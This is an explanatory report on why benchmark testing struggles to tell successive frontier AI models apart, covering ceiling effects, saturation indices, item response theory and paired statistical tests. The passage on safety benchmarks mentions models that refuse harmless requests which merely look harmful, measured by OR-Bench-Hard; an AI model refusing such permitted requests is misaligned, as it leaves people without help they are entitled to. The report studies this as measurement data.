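# Why successive frontier AI models are hard to tell apart by testing

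## What it takes to tell a new model from its predecessor

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies release new ones every few months, usually claiming that the new model beats the old. Developers, customers and outside testers check the claim by giving both models the same work and comparing the results. Often the results are equal, or so close that luck could explain the difference. The new model may be no better, or the test may have failed to detect an improvement.

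In this report, adjacent generations are a frontier model and its immediate predecessor, usually from the same developer. A capability gap is a difference in what two models can do, whether or not any test detects it. A missed gap is a capability gap that an evaluation fails to detect.

In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described using a preview of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 over the weekend before its release on 24 November 2025. He used it in Claude Code, a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands, to prepare a new version of his database tool sqlite-utils. The work came to 20 commits across 39 files in two days, with 2,022 additions and 1,173 deletions. Opus 4.5 did most of it, including several large reorganisations of the code. When the preview expired on Sunday evening with a few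 issues still open, Willison switched back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

Sonnet 4.5 was two months old and belonged to a cheaper product line, but Willison (2026) recalls in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that most people considered it the best model available at the start of that month.

He concluded that ordinary production coding was a worse way to evaluate a new model than he had expected. He could not say with confidence that his tasks had identified a meaningful difference, though he did not claim that Opus 4.5 was no improvement. He mostly blamed himself. He used to keep a collection of tasks just beyond the reach of the best models, but the models had solved them one by one. The weekend was also a poor experiment because the two models never did the same work, a problem he did not dwell on. Opus did the large reorganisations and Sonnet did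 what remained. And when a person reads and steers everything, the speed of the work may depend on him rather than on the model.

Willison asked developers to accompany each release with concrete prompts that their previous model fails and the new one solves, which would excite him more than a gain of a few percent on a benchmark. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5 did report testers saying that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 were now within reach, but the passage quoted in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) names no task that a reader could rerun. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said that the model had solved two open problems in black hole physics, which Willison (2026) took as a sign of more ambitious internal benchmarks. A solved problem meets only part of his request, which also calls for a recorded failure by the previous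 model on the same problem.

Developers and governments use evaluations to decide which AI systems need stronger safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biochemistry. If testing fails to show that a new model is more capable than its predecessor, the developer may release it under precautions that suited the weaker model.

### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and each task is called an item. AIME 2025, taken from an American school mathematics competition, has thirty items. One asks for the sum of all whole-number bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The bases are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. *46 posts tagged “evals”* (Willison, 2026) describes running a version that asks each question eight times, so the score is an average over 240 attempts.

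To test a model on a coding task, the tester chooses the model, its instructions and its settings, such as how much it may reason before answering. The harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions, then gives it the task. The model replies with text or with a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. The harness carries out the request and returns the output, and this repeats until the model signals that it is finished or reaches a limit. A grader then checks the result by looking for a particular string, running the program the model wrote, or having another model judge it. Most benchmarks record a pass or a fail for each attempt and report the average.

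That average leaves out nearly everything the model did. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) starts from the observation that a score reduces the transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did during a task, to a single number. One model may fix a bug directly and another only after an hour of failed attempts, but both receive the same score.

The score also depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its best performance. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2, which Willison quotes, recommends telling the model that the code it works on is its own. In Anthropic's trial runs on small programming jobs, Fable 5.2 consolidated duplicated code roughly half the time with that sentence in the prompt and less than a tenth of the time without it. A benchmark of tidy programming that left the sentence out would accurately measure how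 the model behaves under that prompt but underestimate what it can do.

### Scores that bunch together

A test reveals little about the difference between two models if both solve nearly every item or almost none. Suppose a new model can prove theorems that its predecessor can't. On a hundred primary school sums, the old model might get 98 right and the new one 99. This is a ceiling effect. On a hundred problems that professional mathematicians have failed to solve, the two might score 0 and 1, which is a floor effect.

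METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracked a prominent measure: the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The figure had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, and METR then said that its current methods could no longer measure it accurately.

While ceiling and floor effects describe what happens to information in a test, saturation and stagnation describe the state of a benchmark with respect to the best current models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models score near its ceiling and can't be told apart statistically. The ceiling can be below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for six of a hundred vocabulary questions, five leading models that all score 93 or 94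 have saturated the benchmark. The paper defines a benchmark as stagnated when its top models can't be told apart although they score well below the ceiling. For example, a benchmark of a hundred legal puzzles has stagnated if the five top models each solve 51 to 53 and the puzzles they miss have no defects.

Akhtar and colleagues list several possible causes of stagnation: limits shared by the models, noise in the evaluation, a test that is not sensitive enough, and artifacts such as repetitive patterns in the items. Scores may start moving again when a new kind of model appears. In practice, they find it hard to tell which state a benchmark is in, because reliable estimates of its noise and ceiling rarely exist. They use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling and base a formal index of saturation on it, so a benchmark can register as highly saturated when a cluster of models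 is stuck at 52%.

Developers often stop reporting a test once models' scores on it are close together. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. But *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) rightly warns that a missing score doesn't always mean the test is saturated, since a developer may also drop a test because of its cost or because the result is unflattering.

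### Four ways to miss a gap

The simplest way to miss a difference between two models is to use a test with no separating task, that is, no task that one model reliably solves and the other reliably fails. If both models can do every task, repeating the test will not help. This probably best describes Willison's weekend. The choice of test can matter a lot even when scores are well below 100%. In November 2025, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3 Pro led by 54.2% to 42.8%. These models are rivals rather than successive generations, but someone who ran only SWE-bench Verified would have called them equal.

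A test can lack separating tasks because its items are too short. Suppose the old model gets each step of a job right 95% of the time and the new one 99.9%, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. On single-step items, both models nearly always pass, and their scores differ by about five percentage points. Over fifty steps, the old model finishes 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its jobs, and the new one finishes 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. If a person is there to correct each mistake, most of that difference disappears.

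Even a test that contains separating tasks may have too few to stand out from its noise. In an invented benchmark of 100 items, both models always solve 60 and never solve 20. On 18 more, each model independently succeeds half the time. The last two are separating tasks that only the new model solves, so the true gap is two points. Luck on the 18 uncertain items gives the difference between the scores a standard deviation of √(18 × ¼ + 18 × ¼) = 3 points. As a result, the new model ties or scores lower in about three comparisons out of ten.

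Even with the right tasks, test conditions sometimes hold the stronger model back. CompileBench, a benchmark in which models must compile old or awkward software, uses one minimal harness for every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 family solved only 60% of its problems while Claude Opus 4.1 solved all of them, but CompileBench's designers concede that Google's models might do better with a harness tuned for them. More reasoning effort does not always help either. When Willison asked Fable 5.2 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at its highest reasoning setting, the model used 128,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and returned no picture. One setting lower, it drew a good one. Fable 5.1 had managed the highest setting without trouble, so a test run only at that setting would have ranked the successor below its predecessor. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude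 Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, notes that Opus 4.6 also scored better on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, at high effort than at maximum effort, for reasons nobody had explained. He rightly adds that reporting only the better score would be cherry-picking. But testing both models under the same conditions can still hide an improvement if those conditions suit the older model.

The remaining possibility is that the judge cannot see the difference. When no program can check an answer, a person or another model has to, and may lack the skill or the vocabulary. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era*, days of using OpenAI's Codex 5.3 alongside Opus 4.6 left the impression that Codex was somewhat better at finding bugs, but the advantage was hard to state precisely, and the assessment relied partly on what others had written. Models acting as judges can miss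 differences too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports that automated judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked through problems in a way that the judges' reference models had not.

### When the new model is no better

When two models score the same, they may be equally capable or the test may have missed a difference. The best evidence of a missed difference is a task that the new model solves nine times in ten and the old model once in ten. Other people should be able to rerun the task, and both models need a suitable harness and equally careful elicitation. A tester who searches many tasks can find an apparent difference by chance. If both models solve an item half the time, five runs each will produce five successes for the new model and five failures for the old once in 1,024 comparisons, so a tester who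 searches a thousand such items should expect to find about one such result. The tester can check for this by rerunning the task and trying new tasks of the same kind.

A test is evidence that a new model is no better only if it could have detected an improvement. It should have already distinguished other pairs of models that differed by a similar amount, and it needs enough suitable items and runs to do so again. If such a test finds no difference, and the old model also succeeds at the tasks the developer offers as proof of progress, the test is unlikely to have missed a gap of that size. Even then, the result only limits how large the gap can be, and gaps between successive models can be small. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gained 2.0 points over Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified, 4.1 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench and 1.3 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and Willison thought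 the small step in the version number described the change accurately.

A new model can also be better at one thing and worse at another. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that it matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. After more time with it, he wrote in *AI #197* that it was intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's opinion, but it is a reason to ask what a new model is better at before asking whether a test has missed anything.

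Later testimony suggests that there was a gap between Opus 4.5 and its predecessor that early testing missed. Six weeks after his weekend with the model, Willison (2026) wrote that small improvements had carried the November models across "an invisible capability line". In September 2026, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, he still called the improvements incremental but said that they had made coding agents reliable enough for daily use. *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* (Willison, 2026) collects similar views from others, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that coding agents basically did not work before December and basically did afterwards.

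This is decent evidence but well short of proof. The witnesses influenced one another. *November Inflection* (2026), another programmer's account of the same turning point, quotes Willison's line about it. They also credit the models together with the harnesses, and many of them tried the new tools properly only over the December holidays. Willison's own accounts are hard to reconcile. A year later, he remembered Opus 4.5 as the first model in Claude Code whose default result was generally right, yet on the night itself he had gone back to its predecessor and noticed no loss of speed. Since sqlite-utils is open source, a direct check would be simple for as long as Anthropic offers both models. Each model could be run several times from the same commit, with the same issues and the same version of Claude Code, and without a programmer's help.

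## Statistical theory of small differences near the top of a test

How many tasks and runs a comparison of two models needs depends largely on how hard the tasks are for them. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational and psychological testing, makes this precise. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, from a table of who solved what. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

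P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves it half the time. Raising a model's ability by 0.5 multiplies its odds of solving any item by about 1.65.

### What an item reveals about ability

If a model solves an item with probability p, the item's information about the model's ability is p(1 − p). Information is the squared slope of the curve relating ability to p, divided by the variance of the result. For a logistic curve, the slope is p(1 − p). The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p), so the division leaves p(1 − p). Information peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%, which is the mathematical form of the floor and ceiling effects.

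Suppose a new model's ability is 0.5 higher than its predecessor's, and all the items in a benchmark are equally difficult. If the old model scores 50%, the new one should score 62.2%. If the old model scores 95%, the new one should score only 96.9%.

To plan the comparison, a tester chooses a significance level, usually 5%, which is how often the test will report a difference between two equal models. The tester also chooses the statistical power, usually 80%, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. If the two models take separate, independent samples of items, each needs

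n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

items, where p₁ and p₂ are the expected scores.

| Old model's score | Information per item | New model's score | Items needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 62.2% | about 250 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 86.8% | about 460 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 96.9% | about 1,670 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.4% | about 8,200 |

The model improves by the same amount in every row. For small gains, the number of items needed is roughly 15.7 divided by the product of the information and the square of the ability gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number.

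Longer tasks can bring a comparison back to the informative part of the curve. In the fifty-step job described earlier, a gain from 95% to 96.9% on each step raises the share of finished jobs from about 8% to 21%, and about 110 jobs per model would be enough to detect it. But 110 jobs contain up to 5,500 steps, compared with 1,670 when the tester scores single steps. Long tasks therefore reduce the number of items to write but may not reduce the amount of work the models have to do.

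### How the useful items move

A task separates two AI models if one succeeds on it at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%. In the one-parameter model, this is possible only if their abilities differ by at least 4.4. The tasks that separate models with abilities of 0 and 5 have difficulties between 2.2 and 2.8. Separating the model at 5 from a later model at 10 requires tasks with difficulties between 7.2 and 7.8. The required difficulty rises as models improve, but the difficulties of the tasks in a fixed benchmark don't change.

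Adjacent generations may be much closer than that. If their abilities differ by 0.5, their success rates differ by only 12 percentage points even on the item that best separates them, whose difficulty is midway between the two abilities. After six more generations with the same gap in ability, the success rates of the newest pair on that item would differ by 2.3 points.

Taken literally, the one-parameter model implies that no task can reliably separate two AI models of nearly equal ability. If a task does separate them repeatedly, the ability gap may be larger than it looked, success on that task may depend on ability more steeply than the formula allows, or the new model may have gained a particular skill.

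A benchmark can also miss a gain in a particular skill entirely. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider a model that improves only within a certain band of difficulty. If two neighbouring benchmark items differ in difficulty by at least the width of that band, the whole improvement can fall between them. Sun, Yu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no statistical test detects the improvement more often than it raises a false alarm, however many times the tester reruns each item.

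Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight had a gap of at least 0.1. The largest gap was 0.158 in AIME 2025, which has 30 items, and 0.165 in HumanEval, a Python coding benchmark with 164 items, so short tests are not the only explanation for gaps. Their argument is in some tension with the one-parameter model they use to estimate difficulty. In that model, a gain in ability raises the chance of success at every difficulty, so a gap can't completely conceal it. Their theorem matters to the extent that real improvements depart from that model.

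### Comparing two models on the same items

The figure of 1,670 items assumed separate samples. Testers normally give both models the same items, which allows a better analysis. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for language models, drawing on methods that other sciences had long used. A paired comparison subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item and then analyses the differences. Its variance is

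Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so pairing helps to the extent that the models find the same items hard. If every item were equally difficult for both models, pairing would gain nothing. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and the models usually agree on which are which.

For pass-or-fail results, the exact McNemar test uses only the items on which the two models disagree. Suppose that on 200 items the new model solves 6 that the old one failed and fails 2 that the old one solved. If the models were equally good, each of those 8 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 74/256, or about 0.29, so a net gain of four items is weak evidence of improvement.

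If the old model fails only five of 200 items, the new model can gain at most five. Even if it solves all five and loses none, a single run won't show a significant difference at the 5% level. In an exact two-sided McNemar test, five gains and no losses give a p-value of 0.0625, while six gains and no losses give 0.031.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models question by question to estimate how much pairing helps. On many benchmarks, when each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of items. This formula gives half the variance of an unpaired comparison, so pairing would cut the 1,670 items in the example to about 840.

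Wang's rule can also be applied to published scores. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, so for scores between 70% and 80% the standard error of a difference is about two points, and a difference must be about four points to be significant at the 5% level. Sonnet 4.5's one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.1's two-point gain over Opus 4 both fall well short of that, unless the developers averaged many runs.

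A paired test requires each model's result on each item, not just published averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish item-level results in a standard form.

### Repeated runs and related questions

A language model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from choosing these particular items rather than other equally good ones. Repeated runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise. Data noise matters when someone uses 500 bug reports to draw conclusions about programming ability, but not when they only want to know whether a model can solve a fixed list of open problems.

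Miller's formula for the number of items in a paired comparison keeps the two apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the score difference the tester wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across items of the true difference between the models. The σ² terms are the prediction noise of models A and B, and the K terms are the number of runs per item for each model. Once the σ²/K terms are small compared with ω², further runs add little and only new items help.

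A test the size of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 items, can easily miss a gain of two or three points. In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark of that size can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one run per item and 7.5 points with ten. These figures should be 12.9 and 6.8 because of an arithmetic slip. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, which makes ω² equal to 1/12, but he uses 1/9. The same slip raises his estimate of the number of items needed to detect a three-point difference from about 727 to about 969.

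Wang's measurements suggest that repeated runs are often worthwhile. For two typical models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points with unpaired single runs, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, testing both on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis couldn't distinguish them. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised it to 3.5. Averaging over checkpoints isn't quite the same as rerunning one finished model, but it helps for the same reason.

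Miller advises against trying to remove prediction noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer, so each question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and reruns can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour the test was supposed to measure.

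Related items also make a score less precise than the number of items suggests. MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, contains 250 problems in ten languages, which makes 2,500 items. A model that misunderstands a problem in French will probably misunderstand it in German. When Miller accounted for these groups in results for Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has several questions about each of 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, so its 9,622 questions measure the average about as precisely as a thousand independent ones would. Repeated attempts at the same item are related too, so a tester who treats 240 attempts at AIME's thirty problems as 240 independent problems will overstate the precision of the average.

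Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that error bars based on the normal distribution are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model solves all 30 items on a test, the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/N), gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a 95% chance of solving each item would get all 30 right about one time in five. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, that remain usable with so few items.

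### When a difference is not significant

In the result with six gains and two losses, the estimated improvement is 2 points out of 100, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.8 points. The newer model could plausibly be anywhere from slightly worse to nearly five points better, so the result does not show that the models are equal.

The test was also unlikely to detect a real gain of that size. If the new model's true rates were 3% gains and 1% losses, a single run on 200 items would reach significance only about 17% of the time. Someone who read each non-significant result as "no improvement" would therefore usually miss the gain. Raising the detection rate to 80% would take roughly 800 items.

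Showing that two models perform equally well requires a separate test. The tester decides beforehand how large a difference would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose that on a 200-item test, each model solves 4 items that the other fails. The interval is then about −2.8 to 2.8 points, which just fits inside a margin of three points.

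But a three-point margin is wide near the ceiling. An AI model that goes from 95% to 98% has cut its failures by more than half, and in the one-parameter model its ability has risen by 0.95, nearly twice the gain in the worked example. Testers who use a margin suited to the middle of the scale may therefore judge two very different models equal near the top.

### Where the theory may fail

The formulas above assume that every item distinguishes between strong and weak models equally well. A two-parameter version gives each item its own discrimination, a, which sets how steeply success rises with ability. The information becomes a²p(1 − p). Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this version to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected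 the one-parameter model on all eight. At the same success rate, an item with ten times the discrimination carries a hundred times the information, so a few highly discriminating items may provide more information than hundreds of ordinary ones.

Choosing good items helped most when the test was very short. On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten items chosen to suit each model's estimated ability predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With fifty items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight.

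In the one-parameter model, two AI models that solve the same number of items receive the same ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, their estimates can differ if they miss items with different discriminations. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability, warns that ability is a quantity defined by the chosen statistical model rather than a more accurate reading of the score. A difference in estimated ability between AI models with equal raw scores is only as credible as the discrimination values used to calculate it.

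A single number may not describe what models can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that a person can recognise a friend by face or by voice, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Two models may likewise reach the same score through different abilities. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, and three factors explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A new model that refuses more of everything could therefore score higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third, and keep much the same average.

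These are safety benchmarks. Scores on capability benchmarks generally correlate strongly with one another, which is some reason to expect a single dimension to work better for capabilities. But a strong correlation across models ranging from tiny to enormous doesn't show that two models of similar ability differ along that same dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 8,911 pairs of models and found only 41 that a 40-item test couldn't separate on any of the eight benchmarks. Of those pairs, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same vendor. Yet the two models in a pair typically gave different results on about 1,000 of roughly 5,000 items. Some of that is prediction noise, and a difference isn't necessarily an improvement, but models with matching ability estimates can still behave quite differently.

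The curve may also have the wrong shape, since accuracy may level off below 100%. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that no model can be perfectly reliable at a task whose correct output depends on information missing from the prompt. Wrong answer keys also lower the ceiling. Suppose the curve flattens at 94%. For a model scoring 93%, p(1 − p) gives the information per item as 0.065, but the true value is about 0.0015 because the model is already close to the ceiling. A tester who assumes a ceiling of 100% will plan a test with far too few items.

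Ability estimates also depend on which models are in the sample. Tests of people often have thousands of test-takers, while benchmarks have many items and few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

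Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the theory in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Because the true abilities in a simulation are known, they could check the estimates directly. Classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Samples of frontier models tend to have both problems, since they are small and the models often cluster near the top. For example, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses item response theory to define the true capabilities that its judges try to predict, with only fifteen or sixteen models in each main comparison. The study keeps item difficulties fixed from one half-year to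 the next, which should help, but its "true" values are still estimates.

The newest model's ability is usually the hardest to estimate. If no model in the sample has solved an item, an analyst can tell from the data only that the item is too hard for those models, not how hard it is. Similarly, a model that solves every item has no finite ability estimate unless the analyst assumes something about how abilities are distributed. Suppose a test has thirty items of difficulty 0. Without such an assumption, an older model with 29 correct answers has an estimated ability of 3.4, and the newest model, with 30, has an infinite one. If the analyst assumes, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do, that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, the most probable values become about 2.1 and 2.4. The size of the newest model's lead then depends on that assumption as well as on its one extra correct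 answer.

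## The record of benchmark scores and task lengths

Akhtar and colleagues collected the top five scores on each of 60 text-only benchmarks to find out how often benchmarks stop separating the best models. They drew most of the benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added some highly cited and less common kinds of test. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, size, answer format and whether the test data were public.

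The saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the effective number of items. The index is 1 when the five scores are equal and approaches 0 as their spread grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

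These figures depend heavily on m, which Akhtar and colleagues set to the square root of the actual number of items. If the top model scores 95% on a 200-item test and the fifth-best scores 92%, m is about 14 and the index is 0.90. If m were the full 200, the index would be 0.23, which counts as "low". They chose the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full count would make the largest tests look unsaturated. Related questions do reduce the effective size of a test, but rarely as much as taking the square root does. Even DROP was equivalent to about a thousand independent questions, but the square root of its item count is only 98.

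An index of 0.7 corresponds to an R of about 0.6. On a 200-item test, the usual standard error is 3.8 times smaller than the one in the index, so the same spread would be 2.2 standard errors, enough for significance at the 5% level. A benchmark can therefore count as highly saturated even when an ordinary significance test can distinguish its first model from its fifth. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full item count, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks barely changed. Their study is good evidence about which benchmarks are more compressed, but much weaker evidence that half of them can no longer distinguish the top models.

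The index can also make a benchmark look more useful than it is for comparing adjacent generations. If the top five scores are evenly spaced, the gap between neighbouring models is only a quarter of the spread used to calculate R.

### What predicts saturation

Larger tests had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula depends on the number of items. If two models score 95% and 92%, the index is 0.90 on a 200-item test and 0.35 on a 20,000-item test. More items improve precision, but the data can't show how much of the association comes from other features of large benchmarks.

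By this measure, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, though age was one of the more consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. The figure for young benchmarks seems more important than the trend because, even on a generous reading of the index, many tests lose much of their power to separate the top models within two years.

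Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. In their summary slides, they put this more strongly, claiming that private test sets have "no protective effect". But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated and privacy makes no difference, there is about a one in sixteen chance that all four private ones would be unsaturated. So even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

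The comparison of answer formats had more data, with 28 closed-ended benchmarks and 31 that required models to generate an answer, but it also showed no meaningful difference in saturation. A benchmark that asks for a written answer can still have a fixed set of questions and a maximum score, so this result is weak evidence about open-ended research tasks.

### How long hard tests last

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, declared the usual way of building reasoning benchmarks obsolete. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes this method as using text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer within several hours. GPQA was built this way and, in Epoch AI's view, remained useful for a remarkably long time, but it is now saturated too.

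A hard test may be most useful for only one generation of models. On GraphWalks, which tests how well a model keeps track of a large amount of data in its prompt, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80%, while earlier scores had been below 40%, according to Epoch AI. That gap clearly separated the model from its predecessors, but the next model can gain at most 20 points, and fewer if the test's answer key contains errors.

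A suite for measuring what models can do without writing out their reasoning became outdated almost as fast. Its designers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that models might manage tasks of more than 7 minutes under this restriction by 2028, and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that GPT-6 Astra was already close to saturating the suite, so the results could show that it had beaten the forecast but not by how much. The estimate of its limit ran from 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

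Models can still improve their scores on newer benchmarks of professional work, but many of these benchmarks are small. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 multi-step assignments. On a pass-or-fail test of that size, Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 4.5 points for scores near 50%, so a difference would have to be about 9 points to be significant. The reported measure gives partial credit, which reduces the noise and may make the gain significant, and item-level results would show whether it does.

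The same test also scored Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on different sets of tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had been used. If those nine were unusually hard or easy, their removal could account for part of Astra's 5.5-point lead.

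Combining many tests doesn't necessarily separate the leaders. In November, Zvi found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tied at 62 on the index published by the firm Artificial Analysis, unless Fable 5.2 ran at its maximum setting. The order at the top therefore depends on how much computing a tester considers fair.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A record that covers several years has to connect tests given to different generations of models. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that resembles item response theory but treats whole benchmarks as the items. The index can compare two models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. For example, if an old model and a middle one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the old and new models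 can be compared through the middle one.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts GPT-6 Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a long-run increase of 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's internal version of the index. At 14 points a year, a model released three months after its predecessor would typically score 3.5 points higher.

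The choice of benchmarks can easily change a difference of that size. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trails it by three, 164 to 167, on software engineering benchmarks alone. An index with more software tests and fewer mathematics tests could put Fable 5.1 first. The choice of benchmarks can also change the gap between two generations from one developer when the new model has improved mostly in one field. Because the method estimates all the models and benchmarks together, new scores for other models can change a model's index score without anyone retesting that model.

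These problems matter less over longer periods. Four years at 14 points a year adds up to 56 points, and no plausible reweighting would cancel that gain. The index also agrees reasonably well with METR's measure of task length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent estimates. By the same rule, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 corresponds to tasks about 32% longer, a difference well within the uncertainty of METR's measurements.

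A high ECI score doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### Measuring models by task length

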